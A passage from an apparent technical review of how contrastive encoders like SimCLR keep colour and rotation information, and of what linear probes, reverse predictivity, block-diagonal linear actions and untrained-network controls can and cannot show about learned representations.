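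With 8,190 negatives, all at similarity 0, and a temperature of 0.1, this raises the loss from 0.316 to about 0.323. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss rises from 0.000017 to 0.000018. Removing hue would still lower the loss slightly, but training may stop long before that happens.

Now let a linear probe predict cos θ from the first hue coordinate. The signal in that coordinate has a variance of 0.05² × 0.5 = 0.00125. Suppose that other properties of the image add noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, or a variance of 0.000025. Then

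$$R^2 = \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{noise variance}} = \frac{0.00125}{0.001275} \approx 0.98$$

and the best weight is 19.6. Making the signal and the noise ten times smaller would leave R-squared at 0.98 and raise the weight to 196. If the noise alone grew tenfold, R-squared would fall to 0.33. The probe's success depends on how clean the signal is, whereas the loss depends on how large it is.

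With a ridge penalty, size matters to the probe too, as in the earlier example of colour stored at a tenth of its scale. For this signal, the results are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Best weight | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 18.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 11.0 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Two researchers could therefore probe the same features and disagree about whether they contain hue. Rescaling every coordinate to a variance of 1 before fitting the probe would help here, because hue has its own coordinates. If training had spread hue thinly over all 512 coordinates, most of each coordinate's variance would come from shape, and rescaling would barely strengthen the hue signal.

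Limits on the weights also help to explain why a linear head can reduce a linear classifier's accuracy. The classifier could undo any shrinking by the head with larger weights. But Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023), in *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, point out that ordinary training favours solutions that separate the classes widely with small weights, so shrunken directions affect the classifier's predictions less. They trained linear heads on a frozen SimCLR encoder and found that the directions that distinguished the classes were mainly among those the head stretched most and those it shrank most. At higher temperatures, more of this class information lay in stretched directions, and a classifier on $z$ did better.

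### How invariant are trained encoders?

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021), Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues measured invariance layer by layer in a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR on small photographs. They made two randomly altered copies of each test photograph and compared the two sets of codes using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 if the pattern of similarities among the images is the same in both sets. SimCLR's score rose with depth, most steeply in the last few layers. In a network trained with labels, the score fell through most of the layers and rose slightly near the end.

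Colour can be readable even when the CKA score is high, because directions with large variance dominate the score. In the example with the small hue circle, suppose the shape part varies equally in ten directions and is the same in both views. The CKA between two sets with unrelated hues is then 0.99997 if the noise is ignored, but an unpenalised probe still predicts hue with an R-squared of 0.98.

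Training a network for invariance can even make its remaining responses to image changes more predictable. *SEIS* (2026) scores invariance separately from equivariance, the property that features change predictably when the image does. In image classifiers and in the encoders of networks that reconstruct images, invariance rose with depth and equivariance fell. Training the classifiers with geometric augmentations made them more invariant to those changes and also raised an equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. These networks did not use SimCLR's loss, so the result shows only that the two properties can increase together.

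In *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues tested more directly whether a contrastive loss removes unshared information. They trained one encoder on images and another on lists of the images' attributes, with a contrastive loss that matched each image to its list. In each run, the lists left out one attribute, so recording it did not help the image encoder with the matching task. They then used a linear classifier to predict the missing attribute from the image code. The table gives the percentage of the initial uncertainty about the attribute that the classifier removed, averaged within each category. A code with no information about the attribute would score 0.

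| Missing attribute | dSprites | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 16.1% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| Shape | 77.1% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| Size | 66.3% | 37.8% | 7.2% |
| Object colour | not applicable | 68.8% | 54.1% |

Every category left a trace, and object colour survived well in both datasets that vary it. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional architecture may explain why some attributes survive better than others. However, a small vision transformer kept nearly as much colour (63.5% and 53.5%). Deeper encoders and higher temperatures tended to remove more of the missing attributes. The temperature effect agrees with the calculation above, in which the penalty for keeping hue almost disappeared when the temperature fell from 0.1 to 0.05.

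The pressure to remove colour is somewhat weaker here than in SimCLR. The code for a list without colour has no colour part, so a hue circle of radius 0.05 in the image code lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.99875. When both codes contain unrelated hues, as in SimCLR, the average similarity is 0.9975, which is twice the drop. The results show that a contrastive loss can leave much unshared colour in the code, but the percentages may not carry over to SimCLR.

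### Which explanations fit the coloured digits?

In the digit experiment, colour and rotation both varied freely between the two images in a positive pair, so partial augmentation can't explain why a probe could read colour. The projection head can explain it only if Koyama and colleagues used one and probed the layer before it, which is unclear from their description.

If the loss acted directly on the 512 numbers the probes read, the best remaining explanation is that training made the features nearly, but not exactly, invariant to colour and rotation. An R-squared of 0.91 for colour would need a signal with about ten times the variance of the noise, but that signal could still be tiny. The overlap score doesn't measure the size of the changes caused by colour and rotation, because it normalises them. Comparing the distance between a digit and its recoloured copy with the distance between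 different digits would show how small the colour signal is.

Colour and rotation probably survive partly because the code is long. A digit's shape presumably needs far fewer than 512 numbers, and the theorem's loss requires spare outputs to carry something new. If the other outputs completely determine one output, the entropy is minus infinity, so the encoder has to add style once it has encoded all the content. SimCLR's actual loss is less strict. When a partner's hue is unrelated to the image's own, hue doesn't help predict the partner, so spare outputs make hue easy to keep but not useful.

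Colour doesn't always survive under similar conditions. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained SimCLR without a projection head on 3s and 5s in shades of red or blue. Their encoder's output had only 16 numbers. With crops and blur as the augmentations, a linear classifier could tell reddish digits from bluish ones with 68.8% accuracy. Adding colour jitter lowered its accuracy to 49.0%, no better than guessing, even though separating red from blue is much easier than predicting an exact hue.

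The shorter code may be the reason, since it would have less room for hue alongside shape. But Lewis and colleagues also used crops and a different encoder, so the comparison with Koyama and colleagues' digits can't isolate the cause. In another comparison without colour jitter, adding a projection head appeared to leave more colour information in the encoder's output.

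## Does a successful probe reveal a hidden decomposition?

Koyama and colleagues suggested that their SimCLR code might have a hidden structure despite its mixed coordinates, because linear regressions could predict colour and angle from it. A successful probe does reveal some structure, since its output is an unmixed coordinate. But the digit probes give at most five such coordinates out of 512, and they don't show how the encoder arranged the rest.

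### A probe's output is a coordinate

Suppose the weights $w$ recover a digit's redness exactly, at every angle:

$$w \cdot h + b = \text{redness}$$

Turning the digit doesn't alter its redness, so it doesn't alter the probe's output $w \cdot h$ either. A change of basis can use any weighted sum of the old coordinates as a new coordinate. Using $w \cdot h$ gives the new code a coordinate that changes with colour but not with rotation.

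Accurate probes for red, green and blue, and for the sine and cosine of the angle, would give five coordinates of this kind but would not constrain the other 507.

With an imperfect probe, the new coordinate also varies slightly with factors other than the attribute. For a least-squares probe, R-squared equals the squared correlation between the readout and the attribute. In the digit experiment, R-squared for colour is about 0.91, so redness accounts for about 91% of the readout's variance. Rotation can account for at most the remaining 9%, and some of that may come from the digit's shape. Turning a digit through a full circle and plotting its redness readout would show how much comes from rotation.

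The clean coordinates may also hold very little of the code's variance. Let $c$ and $r$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the code be $(c,\ r,\ 10cr)$. Linear probes read both attributes perfectly, but the third coordinate, which changes sign when either attribute changes alone, holds 100/102 of the variance, or about 98%.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, propose measuring this by running the regression backwards. Their score, reverse predictivity, is the share of the code's variance that a linear map from the attributes can predict:

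$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - Wy - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $y$ lists the attributes, $\bar{h}$ is the average code, and we fit the matrix $W$ and the constant $\mu$ by least squares. The score is about 0.02 for the code $(c,\ r,\ 10cr)$.

In one simulation, a small network learned to recover two hidden numbers from 256 scrambled ones, using a linear readout on 1,024 features. The readout's R-squared, the ordinary probe score, was 1.000 whether or not training included a strong penalty on large weights, but reverse predictivity was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. Reading weakly stored numbers takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the hidden numbers into the directions with the most variance.

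Kutluozen and colleagues also tested six pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv3, and found that their codes were far from consisting mostly of the attributes.

A low score can be misleading. A list of $r$ numbers can never predict more variance than the code's $r$ largest principal components contain, so Kutluozen and colleagues recommend comparing the score with that ceiling. The score can also be low when a code represents an attribute faithfully but along a curve. Suppose a code's six coordinates are the sines and cosines of $\theta$, $2\theta$ and $3\theta$, where $\theta$ is a digit's angle. The code contains only rotation, but the sine and cosine of $\theta$ predict only a third of its variance. Reverse predictivity measures how much of the code the probes leave unexplained, but it can't show whether the unexplained part separates colour from rotation.

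### Three possibilities for the other dimensions

The simplest possibility is that the code consists of separate blocks hidden by a change of basis. In the right basis, recolouring a digit would change one set of coordinates and rotating it would change another.

The second possibility is that the code is still a sum of a colour part and a rotation part, but the two parts share dimensions, so no change of basis can give each its own coordinates. An extreme version is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this idea as three conditions: the code has many more feature directions than coordinates, the directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few features are active at once.

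The third possibility is a code that binds the attributes together, as the coordinate $10cr$ does. Such a code is curved, but a curved code doesn't always bind attributes. For example, a code can trace a circle as the hue changes and still keep that circle in a separate block.

One measurement separates the third possibility from the other two. Take a single digit in two hues, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and at two angles, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and compute

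$$D = \big[h(c_1,r_1) - h(c_2,r_1)\big] - \big[h(c_1,r_2) - h(c_2,r_2)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of recolouring at one angle, and the second is the effect at the other. If the code is a sum of a colour part and a rotation part, the two effects are equal, so $D$ is zero. For the code $(c,\ r,\ 10cr)$, the third coordinate of $D$ is 40.

To tell the first two possibilities apart, one collects all the changes in the code that recolouring causes and all those that rotation causes. If colour and rotation occupy separate blocks, zero is the only weighted sum of colour changes that is also a weighted sum of rotation changes. The two sets of directions don't have to be at right angles.

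| Possibility | Effect of recolouring at different angles | Colour and rotation directions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | Same | Independent |
| Overlapping directions | Same | Shared |
| Attributes bound together | Different | Either |

Probe scores limit how much superposition there can be. For any code with $d$ coordinates, the R-squared values of linear probes for mutually uncorrelated attributes add up to at most $d$, so three such attributes in a code of two coordinates average at most 2/3. With 512 coordinates, this limit doesn't force colour and angle into superposition. They are also poor candidates for it, because superposition works best for features that are usually absent, and every digit in the experiment has a hue and an orientation.

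### When the code turns with the image

The strongest kind of hidden structure would be a linear action. This means that for every angle $\theta$ there is one matrix $M(\theta)$ that turns the code of any image into the code of the rotated image:

$$h(\text{image turned by } \theta) = M(\theta)\, h(\text{image})$$

The same matrix has to work for every digit in every colour. Hue would have another family of matrices, $N(\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the size of the hue shift.

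Turning a digit and then shifting its hue gives the same picture as doing the two in the opposite order, so the matrices $M$ and $N$ can be swapped as well. Matrices of this kind that commute all split along the same lines. A single change of basis breaks the code into coordinates that never change and pairs of coordinates $(u, v)$ that turn around a circle. When the image turns by $\theta$ and its hue shifts by $\varphi$, each pair turns by

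$$k\theta + l\varphi$$

where $k$ and $l$ are whole numbers, because a full turn of either kind brings back the original image. The two numbers label the block:

- (0, 0) never changes, so it can hold the digit's shape.
- ($k$, 0) turns only with the digit.
- (0, $l$) turns only with the hue.
- ($k$, $l$), with neither number zero, turns with both, so it belongs to neither attribute.

These are the same four groups that an invariance-adapted code allows. Because of the last group, a linear action doesn't guarantee separation. Consider a code made of the four products of $\cos\theta$ or $\sin\theta$ with $\cos\varphi$ or $\sin\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are now the digit's own angle and hue. After a change of basis, it consists of one (1, 1) block and one (1, −1) block. Changes in angle and hue act linearly on this code, but if angles and hues are spread evenly and independently,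 a linear probe for hue scores 0.

A successful probe for hue therefore rules out a code made up entirely of mixed blocks, but establishes little more, because each probe detects only certain blocks. A probe for the sine and cosine of the angle uses only blocks with $k = 1$ and $l = 0$. It would miss a $(2, 0)$ block, which goes round twice for each turn of the digit and so takes the same value when the digit is upright and upside down.

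Probes for red, green and blue mainly use the (0, 1) block, because a single cosine wave accounts for 95% of the variance in each value around the colour circle. The R-squared of about 0.91 for colour in SimCLR could therefore come from one block of two coordinates, so even the count of three clean colour coordinates may be too high.

A linear action alone isn't a sign of learning, because rotation already acts linearly on raw pixels. Each pixel of a rotated image is a weighted average of pixels in the original.

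### Recovering blocks from models built to have them

The sequence model of Miyato and colleagues provides a way to find these blocks when a linear action exists. It encodes each frame as a 16-by-256 matrix, and a single 16-by-16 matrix $M$ must map every column to the matching column in the next frame's code. Least squares can find $M$ from just two frames because the 256 columns supply enough equations. The encoder and decoder are then trained to reduce the error in the predicted third frame.

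Simultaneous block-diagonalisation is the search for a change of basis $U$ that puts every sequence's matrix into block form. Miyato and colleagues treat the 16 coordinates as points in a network and link two points when a sequence's matrix mixes them, so separate blocks are disconnected clusters. The number of clusters depends on the rank of a matrix built from the links, and they search for $U$ by minimising a smooth substitute for that rank.

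For the moving digits, the search found three blocks of four coordinates, one each for rotation, hue and position. The researchers matched blocks to attributes by hand, changing one attribute at a time and seeing which blocks changed. In most of the digit experiments, the model trained on images of a single digit, the 4.

They tested whether $M$ describes the movement by estimating it from one sequence and applying it to another with the same speeds. The prediction error rose from 6.4 to 15.9. In a variant where a neural network predicted $M$ directly, the error rose from 5.0 to 64.3, and the swap also carried over the appearance of the first digit. The main method's matrices were therefore much closer to a true linear action, though not perfect. On rendered scenes from 3D Shapes, swapping barely changed the error (2.7 against 2.9).

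The method failed on objects turning in three dimensions, where parts disappear from view. It also did worse with two-by-two blocks imposed from the start, so a block structure that exists in principle may still be hard to train directly.

Koyama and colleagues develop a theory for this approach in *Neural Fourier Transform*. They prove that a linear action exists for a compact group of transformations, such as rotations, if some non-trivial measure of similarity between images stays the same when both images are transformed in the same way. They also prove that any two invertible codes with such an action have the same set of blocks, up to a change of basis within the structure. The blocks therefore depend on the transformations and the data, not on the algorithm that finds them.

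A second theorem covers codes too small to hold every block. Under its assumptions, the best such code keeps the blocks with the strongest signal. To test this, Koyama and colleagues built signals from seven waves, two of them weak, and stretched the time axis so that ordinary Fourier analysis no longer revealed the waves. A code with room for five frequencies recovered the five strong ones. In 100 repeats with randomly chosen waves, the false-negative rate was 3.5% and the false-positive rate was 2.2%.

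They also trained a version on pictures of solid objects from different viewpoints and decoded one frequency at a time. Frequency 0 captured properties that don't change with rotation, such as colour, and frequency 1 captured orientation.

The theory does not guarantee that training finds the right code. It also does not determine the scale of each block, so a block's values can be too small for a penalised probe to read.

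### Why SimCLR's training doesn't call for blocks

Both of these models had to make transformations act linearly on the code, whereas SimCLR's loss favours a code that doesn't change under them at all. With perfect training, every $M(\theta)$ and $N(\varphi)$ would be the identity matrix and every block would be (0, 0). The loss does nothing to organise any colour and rotation information left in the code into blocks.

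SimCLR's training pairs also don't distinguish colour from rotation, because both usually change at once. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses three kinds of more informative pairs: pairs that differ in both colour distortion and rotation, pairs with the same colour distortion but different rotations, and pairs with the same rotation but different colour distortions. Each kind goes through its own projection head. The head for colour, for example, learns from pairs that share their colour distortion, so it can keep colour but has to ignore rotation.

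One further term spreads out the outputs of all the heads jointly, which stops the extra heads from copying the digit's shape. Another spreads out the first head's output on its own, to ensure that it captures the shape. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, this recovers the shared content and each separate attribute. The guarantee applies to the heads' outputs, so the encoder's representation $h$, which all the heads share, can still mix the content and the attributes.

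### Do augmentations rotate SimCLR's code?

Gupta, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, tested SimCLR for a strict form of linear action, in which each augmentation rotates all the codes in the same way. They built a method called CARE to encourage this by adding a term to the contrastive loss that penalises any change in the angle between two images' codes when both images undergo the same augmentation. If those angles never change, one orthogonal matrix describes the augmentation's effect on every image's code.

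To measure how close an encoder comes, they put the codes of many images into the columns of a matrix $F$, and the codes of the same images after an augmentation into $F_a$. They then found the rotation $R$ that best matches the two:

$$\min_R \|RF - F_a\|$$

This is Wahba's problem, and it has an exact solution. An error of zero would mean that a single rotation accounts for the change in every image.

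Over 20 random augmentations of small photographs, SimCLR had higher average and worst-case errors than CARE. It also did much worse on a score that compares how much an augmentation changes the distances between codes with how far it moves the codes. An encoder can't do well on this score merely by being insensitive to augmentations.

Another test used codes confined to a circle, where a single angle describes any rotation. Each augmentation moved SimCLR's codes by more varied amounts than it moved CARE's. Most of SimCLR's codes hardly moved, but some moved by more than 120 degrees.

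These results count against a shared rotation in SimCLR, but mainly by comparison with a model trained to have one. Gupta and colleagues don't compare SimCLR's matching error with the error from using no rotation, which would show whether a shared rotation explains any of the movement. The test would also miss some hidden blocks. For example, if a change of basis stretched a hue circle into an ellipse, hue shifts would still act linearly on the code, but not as rotations. The augmentations also included crops and blur, which discard information and can't be undone, unlike turning or recolouring a digit.

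### Do attributes occupy separate subspaces?

Two attributes can occupy separate sets of directions even if neither acts linearly on the code. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured this separation in many image networks, including SimCLR. They took 100 scenes and made 10 versions of each by varying one property at a time: the object's pose, the background, the lighting or the camera viewpoint. "Lighting" covered brightness, contrast, saturation and small hue changes.

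To score pose, for example, they averaged the code of each scene over its 10 poses, so that mostly the effects of other properties remained. They then found the principal components that hold 90% of the variance among these averages. The factorisation score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{variance due to pose within those components}}{\text{total variance due to pose}}$$

A score of 1 means that changing the pose doesn't move the code at all in the directions that mainly represent everything else.

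In their final layers, the trained networks consistently scored higher than an untrained ResNet-50 on all four properties. Training usually made the networks more invariant to background and lighting but less invariant to pose and viewpoint. Training can therefore move different properties into different directions without removing them, which is consistent with separate blocks.

The score can't confirm that idea, however, because unrelated changes usually overlap little in a code with many dimensions. If the other properties occupied 50 directions out of 2,048, a change in a random direction would score 0.976 on average. Lindsey and Issa note that factorisation tends to rise with the number of dimensions.

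The score also fails to detect bound attributes. In the code $(c,\ r,\ 10cr)$, averaging over $r$ leaves only the first coordinate, because both $r$ and $10cr$ average to zero. Changing $r$ never changes the first coordinate, so $r$ gets a perfect factorisation score, and so does $c$ by the same reasoning. Yet 98% of the variance lies in the third coordinate, which depends on both. Lindsey and Issa also note that they leave open how a network arranges a property within its own subspace, which could be along a straight line or a complicated curve.

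### What sparse dictionaries find

A sparse autoencoder looks for overlapping features more directly. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each code as a weighted sum of a few of them. Fel and colleagues trained one on DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer that gives each patch of an image a code of 768 numbers. Their autoencoder had a dictionary of 32,000 directions, used about 8 of them for each patch, and reproduced more than 88% of the variance in the codes.

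That is what superposition would predict, and the directions were spread over many coordinates instead of lining up with single ones. Other findings fit superposition less well. Many directions were more alike than the theory expects, and some came in opposite pairs, like the two ends of one scale. In later layers, a patch's position in the image was confined to roughly two dimensions. The codes of patches from one image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed position information.

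Fel and colleagues propose that a code is instead a sum of several blends. The code for a patch might add a position near "rabbit" among animals, one near "brown" among colours and one near "fluffy" among textures. In such a code, recolouring would have the same effect whatever the texture, so the difference $D$ would be zero. But the blends could still share dimensions, so the proposal doesn't imply separate blocks.

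A good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence of separate features, because a dictionary can also cover a continuous curve piece by piece. Suppose hue traces a circle in two dimensions, and a dictionary has twelve entries spaced evenly around it. The dictionary can then reproduce any hue exactly as a weighted sum of at most two neighbouring entries. The twelve entries would look like twelve colour features, even though they all lie in one two-dimensional block.

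The same ambiguity affects one of the few dictionary findings about orientation. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports entries found only in DINOv2 that respond to the angle or tilt of an image, including one for left views and another for right views. The left-view and right-view entries could be two features or two points on a single scale of orientation. Since DINOv2's training differs from SimCLR's, neither study settles how SimCLR arranges colour and rotation.

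### A test for the digit encoder

The encoder trained on coloured digits is well suited to a decisive test, because an experimenter can set both attributes exactly. One would take 2,000 upright test digits, colour each in 12 evenly spaced hues and turn each coloured version to 12 evenly spaced angles. That gives 144 codes per digit. For every digit, the codes split into four parts:

$$h(\theta,\varphi) = m + a(\theta) + b(\varphi) + e(\theta,\varphi)$$

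Here $m$ is the average of the 144 codes. The rotation part $a(\theta)$ is the average code at angle $\theta$ over all hues, minus $m$. The colour part $b(\varphi)$ is the average code at hue $\varphi$ over all angles, minus $m$, and $e$ is the remainder. If $e$ holds a large share of the variance around $m$, the code binds colour and rotation. If the code has a linear action, $e$ contains exactly the blocks that turn with both angle and hue.

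If $e$ is small, the next step is to check whether the colour and rotation parts share directions. A linear regression, fitted on half of the digits and scored on the other half, would predict the whole vector $b(\varphi)$ from $h(\theta,\varphi) - m$. This extends the ordinary probe from redness to colour's whole effect on the code. An R-squared near 1 would mean that a change of basis can separate colour from rotation, even if their directions aren't at right angles. A clearly lower score would suggest that they share directions.

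A third step would look for a linear action. One fits a single matrix $M$ that predicts each digit's code after a 30-degree turn, and scores it on new digits by

$$1 - \frac{\sum\|h(\text{turned}) - M\,h(\text{original})\|^2}{\sum\|h(\text{turned}) - h(\text{original})\|^2}$$

The score is 0 if $M$ does no better than assuming that the code stays the same, and 1 if it predicts perfectly. It must be computed on new digits, because a 512-by-512 matrix can easily overfit. If $M$ really captures a 30-degree turn, applying it twice should also predict a 60-degree turn. A second matrix $N$ for hue should give the same result whether it is applied before or after $M$. Block-diagonalising the two together would then show which blocks change with the digit's rotation, which with its hue, and which with both.

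If the score here is high and $e$ is large, SimCLR has the hidden structure that Koyama and colleagues suspected, but that structure does not separate colour from rotation. If $e$ is large and no matrix works on new digits, the probes have found a few clean directions in a code that is otherwise neither separated nor linear.

The group-lasso encoder provides a check on the test, because its coordinates already separate colour and rotation. Multiplying its codes by a random orthogonal matrix would make the coordinates look as mixed as SimCLR's, but the test's first two steps should still find a small $e$ and an R-squared near 1.

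## Could an untrained network pass the same test?

A linear probe can often predict an image's attributes from the hundreds of numbers that a network with random weights produces for it. In several experiments on other images, probes read colour from untrained networks about as well as from trained ones. Koyama and colleagues took the success of their linear regressions as a possible sign of hidden structure in the SimCLR code, but their digit experiment needs the same comparison with an untrained network.

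### Why random units are enough

Suppose the input is a pointer at angle $\theta$, given as the two numbers $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. The target is $\cos 2\theta$, which is 1 when the pointer is horizontal and −1 when it is vertical. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, a linear probe on the two input numbers gets an R-squared of 0.

Now pass the input through $d$ random units. Unit $i$ has a preferred angle $\omega_i$, picked at random, and outputs

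$$\psi_i(\theta) = \max(0,\ \cos(\theta-\omega_i))$$

Weighting each unit's output by $3\pi\cos 2\omega_i$ and averaging the results gives an estimate of $\cos 2\theta$ with a mean squared error of about $10.6/d$, where $d$ is the number of units. The target has a variance of 0.5, so the expected R-squared is about 0.79 with 100 units and 0.96 with 512. This works even though no unit has learned anything about pointers, because there are enough different responses for a weighted sum to approximate the target.

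Targets that change quickly are harder. For $\cos 8\theta$, which goes through eight cycles in one turn, the same recipe has an error about 460 times as large. A least-squares probe can find better weights than the recipe's, but rapidly changing targets still need large weights, which magnify any noise. And no number of these units will give a linear probe $\cos 3\theta$, because none of them contains that wave. (Adding a random constant inside each unit fixes this.)

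Kutluozen and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an attribute equals the average, over all possible random units, of each unit's output times some weight. Let $B^2$ be the average squared weight, and let $K$ be the largest output a unit can give. With $d$ units drawn at random, the expected squared error is at most $K^2B^2/d$. For $k$ attributes, a total error below $\varepsilon$ is then achievable with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

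$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2B^2}{\varepsilon\,\delta}$$

Smooth attributes have a small $B$, so they need fewer units.

Linear methods on random features predate current image networks. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) used random features to speed up kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing examples with one another. Fast linear methods on the random features did better than the leading large-scale kernel machines of the time. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) bounded the test error of such methods in terms of the number of random units and the size of the dataset.

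### Fitting random labels

Even if good weights exist, a probe trained on a limited number of images may not find them and may fit chance patterns in the training set instead. If the labels are pure noise, a regression on $p$ features and $n$ images has an expected training R-squared of $p/(n-1)$. With 512 features and 1,000 images, that is 0.51. On new images, the same probe would score about −1 if the features are normally distributed, much worse than guessing the average. With 10,000 images, the two scores would be about 0.05 and −0.05.

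Testing on new images exposes this kind of overfitting, and so does training a second probe on shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used shuffled labels with small networks that track whether a running count is odd or even. Probes trained on the true labels were right at least 99.97% of the time, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

Neither check is enough if the training and test data share a shortcut. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied one such shortcut in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. Most words usually keep the same part of speech from one sentence to the next, so a probe could do well by recognising words and memorising a tag for each. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every distinct word a random tag,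 the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn it only by memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the hidden layer added almost nothing on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared them to thermometers.

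A linear probe on an untrained network built on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained features relied more on recognising words.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random tags is a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy falls substantially when the language model has random weights, so control accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probes.

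For the coloured digits, a control task could assign each handwritten digit a random number and test whether a probe can predict that number when the digit reappears in a new colour and at a new angle. This control would matter less here than in language, because Koyama and colleagues chose hues at random, so recognising a particular 7 doesn't help to predict its colour.

Varying the number of examples used to train the probe is also useful. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained language networks with an untrained one of similar design, using probes with a hidden layer. When the probes had all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the best of the trained networks on parts of speech and 8 points behind on a finer set of grammatical tags. With 1% of the data, it did worse than every trained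 network, and even worse than always guessing a word's most common tag. Measuring accuracy only with plenty of data would have hidden most of what training contributed.

### What probes find in untrained image networks

Alain and Bengio tested an untrained network in their original work on probes. A linear probe misclassified about 8% of raw images of handwritten digits, but only 2% after the images had passed through the first layers of a network with random weights. The first ReLU produced the largest drop in error.

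Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested attributes separately. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, tilting each shape by up to 45 degrees either way. A linear classifier could read colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an older image network. It read shape and texture less well, but above chance.

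Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify the images by one of the three attributes. That attribute became easier to read, unless it could already be read perfectly, while the other two became harder to read than before training, though still above chance. The colour that could be read from a network trained to classify shape was therefore what remained of the colour information the architecture passed through before training. SimCLR training with colour changes also pushes the encoder to ignore colour, so the same could be true of the coloured digits. Hermann and Lampinen did not probe for orientation.

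Trained networks don't always beat untrained ones in other settings either:

- *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) ran linear probes on a network that designs molecules. The scores for an untrained copy were within 0.036 for every chemical property, and the study therefore stopped treating high probe scores as evidence of learned chemistry.
- *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) trained AlexNet on photographs with 80% of the labels corrupted. One type of linear probe then did better on the untrained network.
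- *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used a nonlinear probe on recordings of brain activity. Random weights beat pretrained ones by 9 to 10 points on one dataset and lost by 19 on another task.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus among researchers as being that a probe's accuracy has meaning only relative to a stated control.

### A definition of a linear world model

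Kutluozen and colleagues ask what would distinguish a network that has organised its code around certain attributes from one that merely has enough varied features. They call the first a linear world model. Let $\tilde z$ be the list of attributes, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and none is correlated with another. The code must have the form

$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x)$$

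where $W$ is a fixed matrix, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder uncorrelated with the attributes. The definition also requires the variance of $\varepsilon$ to be at most $\sigma^2$ times the variance that comes from the attributes. With $\sigma^2$ = 0.25, for example, the attributes account for at least 80% of the code's variance. The earlier code $(c,\ r,\ 10cr)$ would need a $\sigma^2$ of at least 50.

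One of the three proposed tests is reverse predictivity, the share of the code's variance that the attributes explain. If the attributes amount to $r$ independent numbers, the ceiling on this score is the share of variance in the code's $r$ largest principal components. Dividing the score by the ceiling gives the fraction of the attainable share that the attributes explain.

Spectral concentration measures how fully the attributes account for the code's leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions hold. It rescales each of the top $k$ principal components to a variance of 1, then averages the share of their variance that is linear in the attributes. For $(c,\ r,\ 10cr)$ with $k = 2$, the first component is $10cr$ and scores 0, while the second is a linear combination of $c$ and $r$ and scores 1. Spectral concentration is 0.5, although reverse predictivity is 0.02.

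The remaining test is whether a probe trained on images in one visual style transfers to images in another style with the same underlying attributes. If the network represents position independently of style, the probe's directions should still predict position in the new style.

Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen attributes, but high scores don't establish one.

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) had already run probes from labels to features in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, but with a different aim. They group the codes into clusters and use a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from its labels. The code $(c,\ r,\ 10cr)$ takes only four values, one for each combination of attributes, so with four clusters it would score perfectly. Unlike reverse predictivity, their method gives a network credit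 for grouping red squares together, whether or not it represents "red" separately.

### Random features in a simulation

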